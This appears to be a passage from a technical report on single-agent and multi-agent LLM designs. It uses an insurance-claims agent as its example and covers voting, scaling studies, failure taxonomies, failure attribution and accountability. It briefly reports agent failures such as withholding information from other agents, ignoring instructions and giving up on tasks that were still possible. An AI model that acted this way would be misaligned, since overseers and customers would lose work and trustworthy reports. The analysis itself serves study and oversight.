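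Less structured work may not divide as neatly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, reports that dividing tasks further doesn't always help, because the guidance passed to a step may not match what the step turns out to need. For example, an extractor given only the police report won't have the policy's start date if it turns out to need it.

Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. A program can compare dates, totals and policy numbers exactly, but two good letters to a claimant will rarely have the same wording. Another model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but that adds another call that can go wrong. When a step has an effect outside the system, the vote has to happen before the step is carried out, so an insurer can ask for three proposed payment orders but must send only one.

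The most serious limit is that voting corrects random mistakes and reinforces systematic ones. If the correct answer isn't the most likely one, more votes make the result worse. Take the police report with two dates, and suppose the small model picks the filing date 80% of the time. A single answer is right 20% of the time, but voting with a $k$ of 3 gives the right date only

$$\frac{0.2^3}{0.2^3 + 0.8^3} \approx 1.5\%$$

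of the time.

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model repeats the same mistakes. Suppose the small model gets the same 97% of routine steps right every time and always fails the other 3%. Voting then changes nothing, and if the difficult steps are spread at random over the claims, the modular run still succeeds 61% of the time. If the mistakes were independent from one answer to the next, a $k$ of 2 would raise this to 93%, for about 3 cents more per claim. To find out which case applies, the insurer can run the same documents through the model several times and see whether it repeats its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times.

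Sinha and colleagues found voting much less helpful. With Gemma 3 12B, taking the most common of several answers at each turn improved results only slightly, and much less than letting the model reason did. This is probably because the model's errors on their task were less random.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the votes are less likely to share a mistake. This would be a reason to mix models even if they all cost the same. Mixing models helps only if they fail on different documents, and a misleading police report could cause several of them to make the same mistake. The insurer could also add a check that doesn't depend on reading the report correctly, such as sending a person every claim for an accident in the first week of a policy.

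## What happens when work is split between several agents

Few tasks divide as neatly as MAKER's puzzle. When several agents share a task, each has less irrelevant text to read but relies on the others' messages, which leave out some information.

### What each agent gets to see

A single agent's context fills up with incidental material. In a long coding session, it holds every file the agent has read and every idea it has dropped, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). A subagent keeps that material out of the main agent's context.

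Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives an example of how information can get lost between agents. Several subagents review a code change, and the security subagent finds a login flaw that also matters to the subagent assessing the software's structure. That second subagent receives the finding only if the orchestrator recognizes the connection and passes it on. Important details often get lost after a few hand-offs like this.

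The same could happen with an insurance claim. Suppose one agent assesses the damage and another looks for fraud. If the damage agent reads a repair invoice dated before the accident but reports only the cost, the date never reaches the fraud agent. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information each part needs rather than by the type of work. Using one agent for each document fits this advice better than using a separate planner, assessor and reviewer, which would all need most of the file.

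### The Google and MIT study

Researchers at Google and MIT ran a large controlled comparison of single agents and teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave every system the same tools and prompts. The April 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures:

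- Single: one agent does everything in one context.
- Independent: three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results.
- Decentralized: three agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

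The table gives a single agent's average score on each benchmark and how far above or below it the best and worst teams scored, in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
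| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the difference between a team and a single agent was −0.3%, so the kind of task mattered far more than having a team. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations, without any of them waiting for the others.

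In PlanCraft, an agent makes an object by looking up its recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A single agent did this in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and all of the agents could already see the inventory.

The claims agent has both independent extractions and judgement steps, so the study supports giving the extractions to separate agents and keeping the judgement steps together. The independent teams' poor scores are not evidence against voting, because their aggregator never compared the answers.

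### Overhead and budgets

Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid. These percentages exactly match the extra turns each team took compared with a single agent, which averaged 7.2 turns per task. A hybrid team averaged 44.3. In one place they describe the overhead as the number of messages between agents, but the independent agents sent each other none.

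All systems reportedly had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. On that budget, a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team only about 110. This would help explain why teams did badly at planning, where each agent has to keep track of many constraints.

But the budgets may not have been equal. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 between them. Judging by the reported number of successes per 1,000 tokens, hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents. If the teams had more computation, their losses on planning are stronger evidence against splitting the work, and part of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra computation.

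### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor affects the score. Leaving out a smaller term, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when $P$ is 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

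The evidence for falling returns also weakens once the analysis allows for the fact that results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues made this correction, the term for falling returns was no longer statistically significant (its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the result that remained significant is that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher. This would be true even if teams helped equally on every task, because some tasks are easier than others.

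The individual scores partly support the threshold. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the best team beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, and in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or more. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because each score comes from just 20 tasks. A single agent may score low through bad luck, and the best of four teams then has a good chance of beating it.

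The regression does not reliably predict the best architecture for a new model. In cross-validation, it correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held back from fitting. But it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best on web research for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The paper's statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores on held-out configurations ($R^2$ = 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little. Summaries that give 180 configurations and an $R^2$ of 0.513 are based on an earlier version of the paper.

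### What "error amplification" measures

The study's best-known figures are probably its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The first figure can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because single agents already failed on 53% of the tasks.

The factors measure how much extra work coordination failures create, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the records of runs. They use a separate measure for failed tasks:

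$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}},$$

where $E$ is the share of tasks that the system fails. They put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates they report gives 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. The paper's introduction encourages the misreading by describing individual mistakes that cascade to the final output.

The trace factor also did not significantly predict performance by itself (p = 0.658). It had a significant negative interaction with the single agent's score, which suggests that this extra work does more harm on tasks a single agent already does well. But the regression gives each architecture the same value of the factor on every benchmark. With only five architectures, it can hardly separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of overhead or other differences between them.

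Single agents left out something established earlier in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the orchestrator combining the agents' findings. Teams also made a new kind of error, coordination failures such as misreading a message or disagreeing about who should do what. These occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralized teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones.

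### Mixing strong and weak models

The main experiment provides little evidence about routing, because all the agents in a team used the same model. Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams that mixed different models on web research. The table shows the centralized teams that each used models from a single company.

| Models | Strong model throughout | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
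|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

A strong orchestrator with weak workers, the arrangement closest to the modular claims agent, gave the worst result in every row. This fits NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra experiment, in which a small trained orchestrator did well by calling larger models. In web research, the workers have to find and judge the evidence, so they need the stronger model. The claims agent gives its small model much simpler work.

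The comparison is therefore evidence against giving weak models open-ended work, but it doesn't test narrow specialists. It measures accuracy but not cost, and its baselines are uncertain because the paper gives the score of the team that used Sonnet 4.5 throughout as 43% in one place and 32% in another. In decentralized teams, mixing models changed the score by −6 to +6 points.

### Separating planning from execution

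Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared three agent designs in a small study for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first used a single context for everything, the second had a planner and an executor that shared a memory, and the third gave planning, execution and memory their own contexts. Each design used GPT-4o and did 15 tasks at each of six noise levels, which ranged from 6 to 25 distractors.

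The single context did better when there was little noise. It scored 8.08 out of 10 for giving tools the right inputs, against 7.12 for fully separated roles, and 7.80 against 6.94 for choosing suitable tools. Its lead on the other three measures, including planning, was at most 0.28 points. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o used the raw record of its actions as a kind of reasoning.

Separated roles slowed down less than the single context as noise increased. When the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, their runs lengthened from 189 to 260 seconds (a factor of 1.38), while the single context's runs lengthened from 71 to 231 seconds (a factor of 3.24). The single context was still faster with 25 distractors. If both trends stayed linear, separated roles would become faster at about 31 distractors. The choice of design affected the quality and speed of the work, but all three designs finished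 every task.

*An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, found a larger benefit from separation. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests for 30 programming problems, three times with each design.

| Design | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 81.1% | $0.083 | $0.10 |
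| Sequential: a planner hands over to a coder | 92.2% | $0.089 | $0.10 |
| Hierarchical: a supervisor directs an analyst and a writer | 54.4% | $0.308 | $0.57 |

The sequential and hierarchical designs both split the work, but their results were 38 points apart. Agha and Miqdad found an information bottleneck at the supervisor in every failed hierarchical task they examined. The sequential design passed a written plan directly to the agent that needed it.

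The sequential design also improved on a single agent that was already at 81%, which doesn't fit a general ceiling of 45%. However, the benefit may have come from planning, and the experiment doesn't show whether a single agent told to plan first would have done as well. The experiment used one model and one benchmark, and the prompts weren't tuned for each design.

### A shrinking advantage

Some early enthusiasm for teams of agents came from experiments with weaker models. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran three multi-agent systems on Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared the results with the original ChatGPT results.

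| Task | ChatGPT, one agent → several | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent → several |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval (code) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% |
| MBPP (code) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% |

Gains in percentage points have to shrink as scores approach 100%, but the share of errors that the teams removed also fell, from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 33% to 6% on MBPP. The exception was AIME, a much harder mathematics test, where teams still did consistently better. They used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens on that test.

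On about 80% of problems, the single agent and the team either both succeeded or both failed. Gao and colleagues think this is because one agent on the team usually has to do the hardest part, and the team can't do better than that agent. Builders who mix models therefore have a reason to find the hardest step and give it the strongest model.

The team of agents also failed some problems that a single agent had solved. In one coding task, the reviewing agents suggested so many unusual inputs that the programmer agent failed it. In a mathematics debate, one agent found the correct answer, 55, but the summary for the next round recorded only that the agents disagreed, and the same agent then answered 28.

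A single agent can keep some of the benefits of specialized roles by loading separate sets of instructions, called skills, when it needs them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this approach was about as accurate as multi-agent systems on three benchmarks, with 54% fewer tokens and half the delay. This is close to the earlier result that one model can play every role in a shared conversation. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* advises builders to try adding skills to a single agent before moving to several agents.

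### Anthropic's "15 times the tokens"

Anthropic's often-cited figure is that multi-agent systems use 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes the full passage, in which single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.75 times as many tokens for a multi-agent system as for a single agent, but this is a rough estimate because people probably give the two kinds of system different tasks.

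*Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports a later Anthropic estimate that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from repeating context for each agent, sending messages and summarizing results.

Anthropic also found that its multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system's agents could divide up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. As in financial analysis, the parts of the task hardly depended on one another.

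In a rare example of a modular system beating a monolithic one, Anthropic found that a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent. But the two systems also differed in the number of contexts and probably in token use, so the result doesn't show how much mixing models helped. Anthropic also makes money from token use, although it says that only valuable tasks justify this design.

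### When a team beats one agent on the same budget

If a team needs several times as many tokens as a single agent, a builder could spend those tokens on the single agent instead. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when the team would still outperform that agent. Its main result covers agents that all judge the same yes-or-no question, in groups that vote and pass their decisions up through layers.

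Let $\mu$ measure how far an agent is above chance, so that it is right with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. An agent with budget $x$ has

$$\mu \approx k x^{\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ says how quickly a single agent improves with more computation. When three agents with small, independent advantages vote, the majority's advantage is about 1.5 times as large as each agent's. Imperfect messages reduce this to $\alpha = 1.5\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is 1 if every vote arrives correctly and 0 if the votes are noise.

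Suppose $n$ agents share a total budget $B$ equally, in groups of three. There are $\log_3 n$ layers, and each multiplies the advantage by $\alpha$. Ignoring the cost of the messages, the final advantage is

$$k\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{\beta}\alpha^{\log_3 n} = kB^{\beta}n^{\,s-\beta}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln 3}.$$

Adding agents helps only if the gain from combining their votes, $s$, is greater than the loss from giving each agent less computation, $\beta$. If messages are passed without error, $s$ is 0.37. If one vote in ten arrives wrong, $s$ falls to 0.17. If more than one in six arrives wrong, $\alpha$ is below 1 and each layer makes the decision worse.

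Liu and colleagues also prove the condition for other group sizes and for agents that share some of their mistakes. Shared mistakes lower $s$ further. The proofs account for the context window, which limits how many messages one agent can read. The tests are simulations that follow the theory's assumptions, so they don't show whether real agents meet the condition. The voting model also leaves out the main advantage that teams had in financial analysis, which was that the agents worked on different parts of the problem.

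### How multi-agent systems fail

The most widely used classification of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it draws on 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks and sorts failures into 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Types of failure include |
|---|---|
| System design | disobeying the task or role instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
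| Misalignment between agents | restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

The share of failures in each group is less settled. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on messages between agents, warns that the percentages differ between revisions of MAST.

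*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix all these failures, because even capable agents fail in a badly organized system. Gao and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Stronger models made both single agents and teams more successful, but the number of problems that only the single agent solved stayed about the same.

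Many of the failures in MAST can also happen with one agent, which can repeat a step, misread its instructions or stop too early. Only a few, such as withholding information from another agent, require more than one. The classification therefore helps a builder find what went wrong in a multi-agent system, but measuring how many failures came from splitting the work would require a comparison with a single agent on the same tasks.

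Agents that belong to different organizations have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep private records. These failures include never discovering that another agent could have helped, and handing out work without combining the results. If the insurer's agent dealt directly with a garage's agent, the insurer would see the messages between them but not the garage agent's record of how it reached its estimate.

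## Tracing a failure and deciding who is responsible

If the claims agent pays for an accident that happened before the policy began, the insurer has to find which step went wrong before fixing it. A regulator may ask how the insurer tested the agent before using it, and someone has to bear the loss. People call all of this "accountability", but a design that helps with one part may not help with the others. For example, a detailed log can show which model misread a date, but not whether the model's supplier, the insurer or the employee who approved the payment is responsible.

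### Finding the step that failed

Researchers call the search for the faulty step failure attribution. The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, some of which developers designed by hand and others of which software assembled automatically. Experts labelled each run with the agent and the step responsible, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have saved the run:

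$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ turns the failure into a success}\}.$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that component, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Suppose the small model misreads the accident date at step 2, and the large model's review at step 20 should have caught it. The small model is at fault under the Who&When rule, but the large model is at fault under the TraceElephant rule. If the models come from different companies, the choice of rule determines which company's product is held responsible.

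Both rules can also miss the real weakness. If the insurer's developers chose to pass only the extracted fields to the review, the review couldn't have caught the wrong date, and the developers' decision doesn't appear in any step of the run.

Automatic methods find the right agent much more often than the right step. On Who&When's automatically assembled systems, *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, identifies the right agent 68% of the time and the right step 46% of the time. On the hand-designed systems, the figures are 73% and 29%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for finding the step, using multiple benchmarks. The table shows how often three of them ranked the right step first.

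| Benchmark | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Who&When, automatically assembled | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-designed | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | 26% | 64% | 91% |

ReCast feeds the log to an open model, takes the model's internal activations at each step, and uses a small trained network to rank the steps. Jin and colleagues didn't test the strongest general models of late 2026, which might do better than GPT-5.6 Luna. Still, models trained for this task have an advantage. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model, trained only to trace failures, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When.

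The high scores on Who&When Pro depend a lot on how its failures were made. *Who&When Pro* replayed a successful run exactly up to some point, inserted one error and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the start of the error was known. But inserted errors may look different from natural ones, and ReCast had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, so the scores on natural failures are a better guide to what an insurer could expect.

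A short list of likely steps can still save time. On the Captain-Agent runs, the step that caused the failure was among the five that ReCast ranked highest 78% of the time. Someone investigating a failed claim could start with those five steps instead of reading all 20.

### Where an error begins and where it appears

A log of hand-overs records what one model passed to the next, but not what the first model had read. In the claims agent's log, the entry "accident date: 3 March" looks normal even though the date is wrong. The mistake may go unnoticed until an auditor questions the payment, and by then several steps that look correct will have relied on it.

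Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is to trace failures when logs omit the model's inputs. TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems, with the full input and output of every model call. Given these records and the correct answer to each task, an agent searching the logs named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When it could see only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, because it records only outputs.

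Early mistakes are especially hard to find in some systems. A bad plan can look reasonable until the work based on it fails. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents, the search found faulty steps in the first third of the run 8% of the time and those in the last third 52% of the time.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. The recovery attempts look worse than the click, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of them. Their system therefore passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps. If $S_i$ is how unusual step $i$ looks on its own, the corrected score is

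$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each one drew on step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The weights come from the attention patterns of an open model that reads the log. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the system found the right step in 48% of the automatically assembled Who&When runs and 34% of the hand-designed ones.

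Short contexts should make this kind of tracing easier. If the extractor reads only its instructions and the police report, a wrong date must come from one of those or from the extractor. In the monolithic run, every step reads everything before it, so a wrong answer could have started at any earlier step. But the monolithic agent's final context contains the whole run in order, unless the harness has shortened it. The modular agent with short contexts leaves one main record and 14 small ones, which the insurer has to store and link.

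*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) correctly calls it "trivial" to identify the agent that caused an outcome when there is only one, but this doesn't tell the builder what to repair. Among the TraceElephant systems, the search found the faulty step in 29.6% of failures by SWE-Agent, a single agent, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. These results give no sign that using one agent makes the faulty step easier to find, but they are weak evidence because SWE-Agent contributed only 44 runs, from software tasks the other systems didn't attempt.

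### Failures without a single faulty step

Some failures may not have one right answer for these methods to find. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts annotated 289 failed runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers argue that benchmarks with a single answer per run make language models look worse at identifying faulty steps than they are. They rank steps by how many experts blamed them, so a builder can investigate the most-blamed steps first.

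Agents also fail by leaving something out. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Most failures happened because the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a person when it could still have finished the task. For only 66 of 596 failures, they could confirm by replaying the actions that success had become impossible after a particular step. For the rest, they marked the failure at the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end.

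On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67% to 96% of cases. On the failures with a confirmed faulty step, it did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting the score of the best rule that reads nothing from every method's accuracy. If the claims agent never looked up whether the customer had paid the premium, a method that names the last step would score well on a benchmark like this but wouldn't help the insurer find the missed check.

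The insurer also has to know that a run failed before it can look for the cause. Naagarajan and Streif used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge the runs, and it labelled 99% of them failures. Measuring how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs worked better. This method ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An insurer can get these activations from a specialist model it hosts itself, but companies that rent out large models don't normally provide them.

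### Running the failed task again

Reading a finished log can't show that a step caused the failure. Classifications such as MAST label failures from finished logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's verification failures are also common in successful runs. It recommends that researchers restore the agent to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue.

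Because a model's answers vary, one new run isn't enough. A builder would need to estimate

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged})$$

from several runs of each kind. For the claims agent, ten corrected runs from each of the 20 steps would cost at most $72 at the monolithic price of 36 cents a run. The insurer might pay that for a disputed $2,000 claim but not for every mistake. Someone also has to supply the right answer for each step.

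Restoring the agent exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested it with a fixed program in place of a language model and simulated tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the agent's place in a sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

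Exact replay may be impossible with a rented model because the customer doesn't control the server. The insurer could repeat a step much more closely on a specialist model it runs itself, and with a 2,000-token input the test would cost almost nothing. The test would show whether the mistake was systematic or random, but not how it affected the later steps, some of which run on the rented large model.

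Re-running has brought modest gains so far. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that gives a reason to use one model to do the work and another to check it. Researchers took wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems and moved them, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models then openly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A large model might therefore question an extractor's date more readily than a date it had written itself. The builder could get the same effect without a second model by presenting the large model's earlier answer as a tool result.

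### Testing the parts and the whole

An extractor is easy to test because each document has one correct date. Suppose it makes no mistakes in $n$ tests. If its true error rate were $\varepsilon$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon},$$

so 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 30 seconds each, a person could prepare the answers in two and a half hours. Testing whole claims takes much longer. If an expert needs 20 minutes to decide what the agent should have done with a claim, 300 claims take 100 hours, and two experts may disagree about some of them.

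The result says nothing about unusual reports, such as those with separate accident and filing dates, unless the test includes some.

Parts that pass their own tests can also fail together. For example, the insurer's extractor might be designed to return each invoice total with tax included, while the model that sets the payment is designed to add tax. Both would pass their own tests, but the insurer would add tax twice and overpay every claimant. Testing the two together, or having both teams follow a written definition of "total", would prevent this.

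In their 2026 conference paper *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh call this kind of interaction a component cascade. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis. A passing moment of stress ends up as a formal report to the employer, even though each component may have done what its makers intended.

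Neumann and Singh find that most audits examine either a model by itself or the finished application from outside. In their invented case, an audit of the model would miss what the database and the classifier added, and an audit of the application might catch the unnecessary report without showing what caused it. Their paper is a conceptual argument, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

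Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that flagged failed runs by comparing the text of a conversation with successful ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, the monitor ranked a failed run as more likely to have failed than a successful one about 80% of the time. When they used a different model as the customer and kept the monitoring method the same, the figure dropped to 55%, barely better than chance.

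A monolithic agent has interactions of this sort too. Neumann and Singh count system prompts, safety filters, search tools, stored preferences and formatting rules as components, and an agent with one model can have all of them. It has fewer places where one model passes its output to another. The modular agent needs tests of its parts as well as tests of the whole, because the tests of the parts show where to look when a whole-claim test fails.

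### When a model changes

Replacing one specialist directly affects only the steps it handles. The insurer can run the old and new extractors on the same stored police reports and have a person review only the reports where their answers differ, which might be 50 out of 5,000. This misses mistakes that both versions make, but it quickly shows whether the change has made anything worse. A smaller test of complete claims can then check how the rest of the agent responds.

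An update to the large model in a monolithic agent can change all 20 steps at once, including the planning that decides what the other steps do. Instructions the insurer adjusted to the old model may work less well with the new one. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, write that suppliers revise leading models without publishing schedules in advance, and only weakly understand what the revised models can and cannot do. If a supplier offers fixed versions, the insurer can choose when to switch, until the supplier retires the old version.

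The modular agent also has this problem, because it still uses a large model for six steps, and it has more parts that can change. If it has one large model and five separate extractors, and each gets two updates a year, the insurer has to approve 12 new combinations a year instead of two. The insurer can decide when a specialist changes if it hosts that model itself, but then it also has to repair any faults.

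### Who has to answer for the result

Finding the cause of a failure doesn't settle who is responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes the agent that caused an outcome from the person or organization that authorized the agent to act. Either can be hard to identify if the records are incomplete, the decisive step is hard to recognize, or the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, under the paper's framework, responsibility can only be assigned to the participating agents as a group.

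It can be impossible to trace an action to a person even when every system involved has valid credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request that passes from a person to an orchestrator, a helper agent and a tool. Each system accepts the previous sender as genuine, but none records who made the original request. The paper cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organizations said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem. The claims agent's harness can fix this fairly simply by attaching the claim number and the responsible employee's name to every call.

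Neumann and Singh call the spread of control among companies a stakeholder cascade. Each company can usually see and change only its own component, so none can observe the whole system. Suppose an outside firm supplies the insurer's extractor, a laboratory supplies the large model and a consultancy connects them. If the agent uses the wrong accident date, each company may be able to defend itself truthfully. The extractor's supplier can say the report was ambiguous, the laboratory can say its model reasoned correctly from the date it received, and the consultancy can say it followed the insurer's specification.

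Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. *AUDITA* (2026) connects it with the "responsibility gap", the idea that a learning system can cause harm for which no person seems fully accountable. It argues that laws requiring event records will achieve little unless the records can be used to work out what caused the harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) similarly argues that systems should record, throughout their life, where each input and decision came from. But in the example above, the three companies could still disagree about who should pay even if the records showed exactly what happened.

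Percy and d'Avila Garcez think contracts can do much to establish who is responsible for a failure. Under their proposal, each company in the supply chain documents its component and guarantees certain results, independent auditors check the guarantees, and customers rely on them. They also want companies to keep monitoring results after launch and users to take responsibility for misuse.

The proposal's example is an invented system, supplied or run by four organizations, that helps a public agency find security threats in public communications. Over time the agency starts monitoring the general population, analysts find prompts that reveal people's political views, and some users get around the safeguards. Auditors inside one organization would probably see only part of this. Under the proposal, the platform company would notice the unusual use, the model's developer would already have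 documented the risk of revealing political views, and the integrator would report that the system was no longer serving its original purpose.

The example assumes that each company notices its part of the problem and reports it, even if that means losing a customer. Percy and d'Avila Garcez accept that such a system would be hard to build, and that powerful companies could capture it or turn it into a show of compliance. They also think some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, may need formal regulation.

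Guarantees for single components also don't cover the accuracy of whole claims. Even if every supplier keeps a promise of 99% correct steps, 18% of 20-step claims could contain a mistake, as in the earlier calculation for the monolithic run. The insurer would have the same problem if a single supplier gave that guarantee for every step. Someone has to take responsibility for the rate of correct claims, most naturally whoever designs and tests the complete agent.

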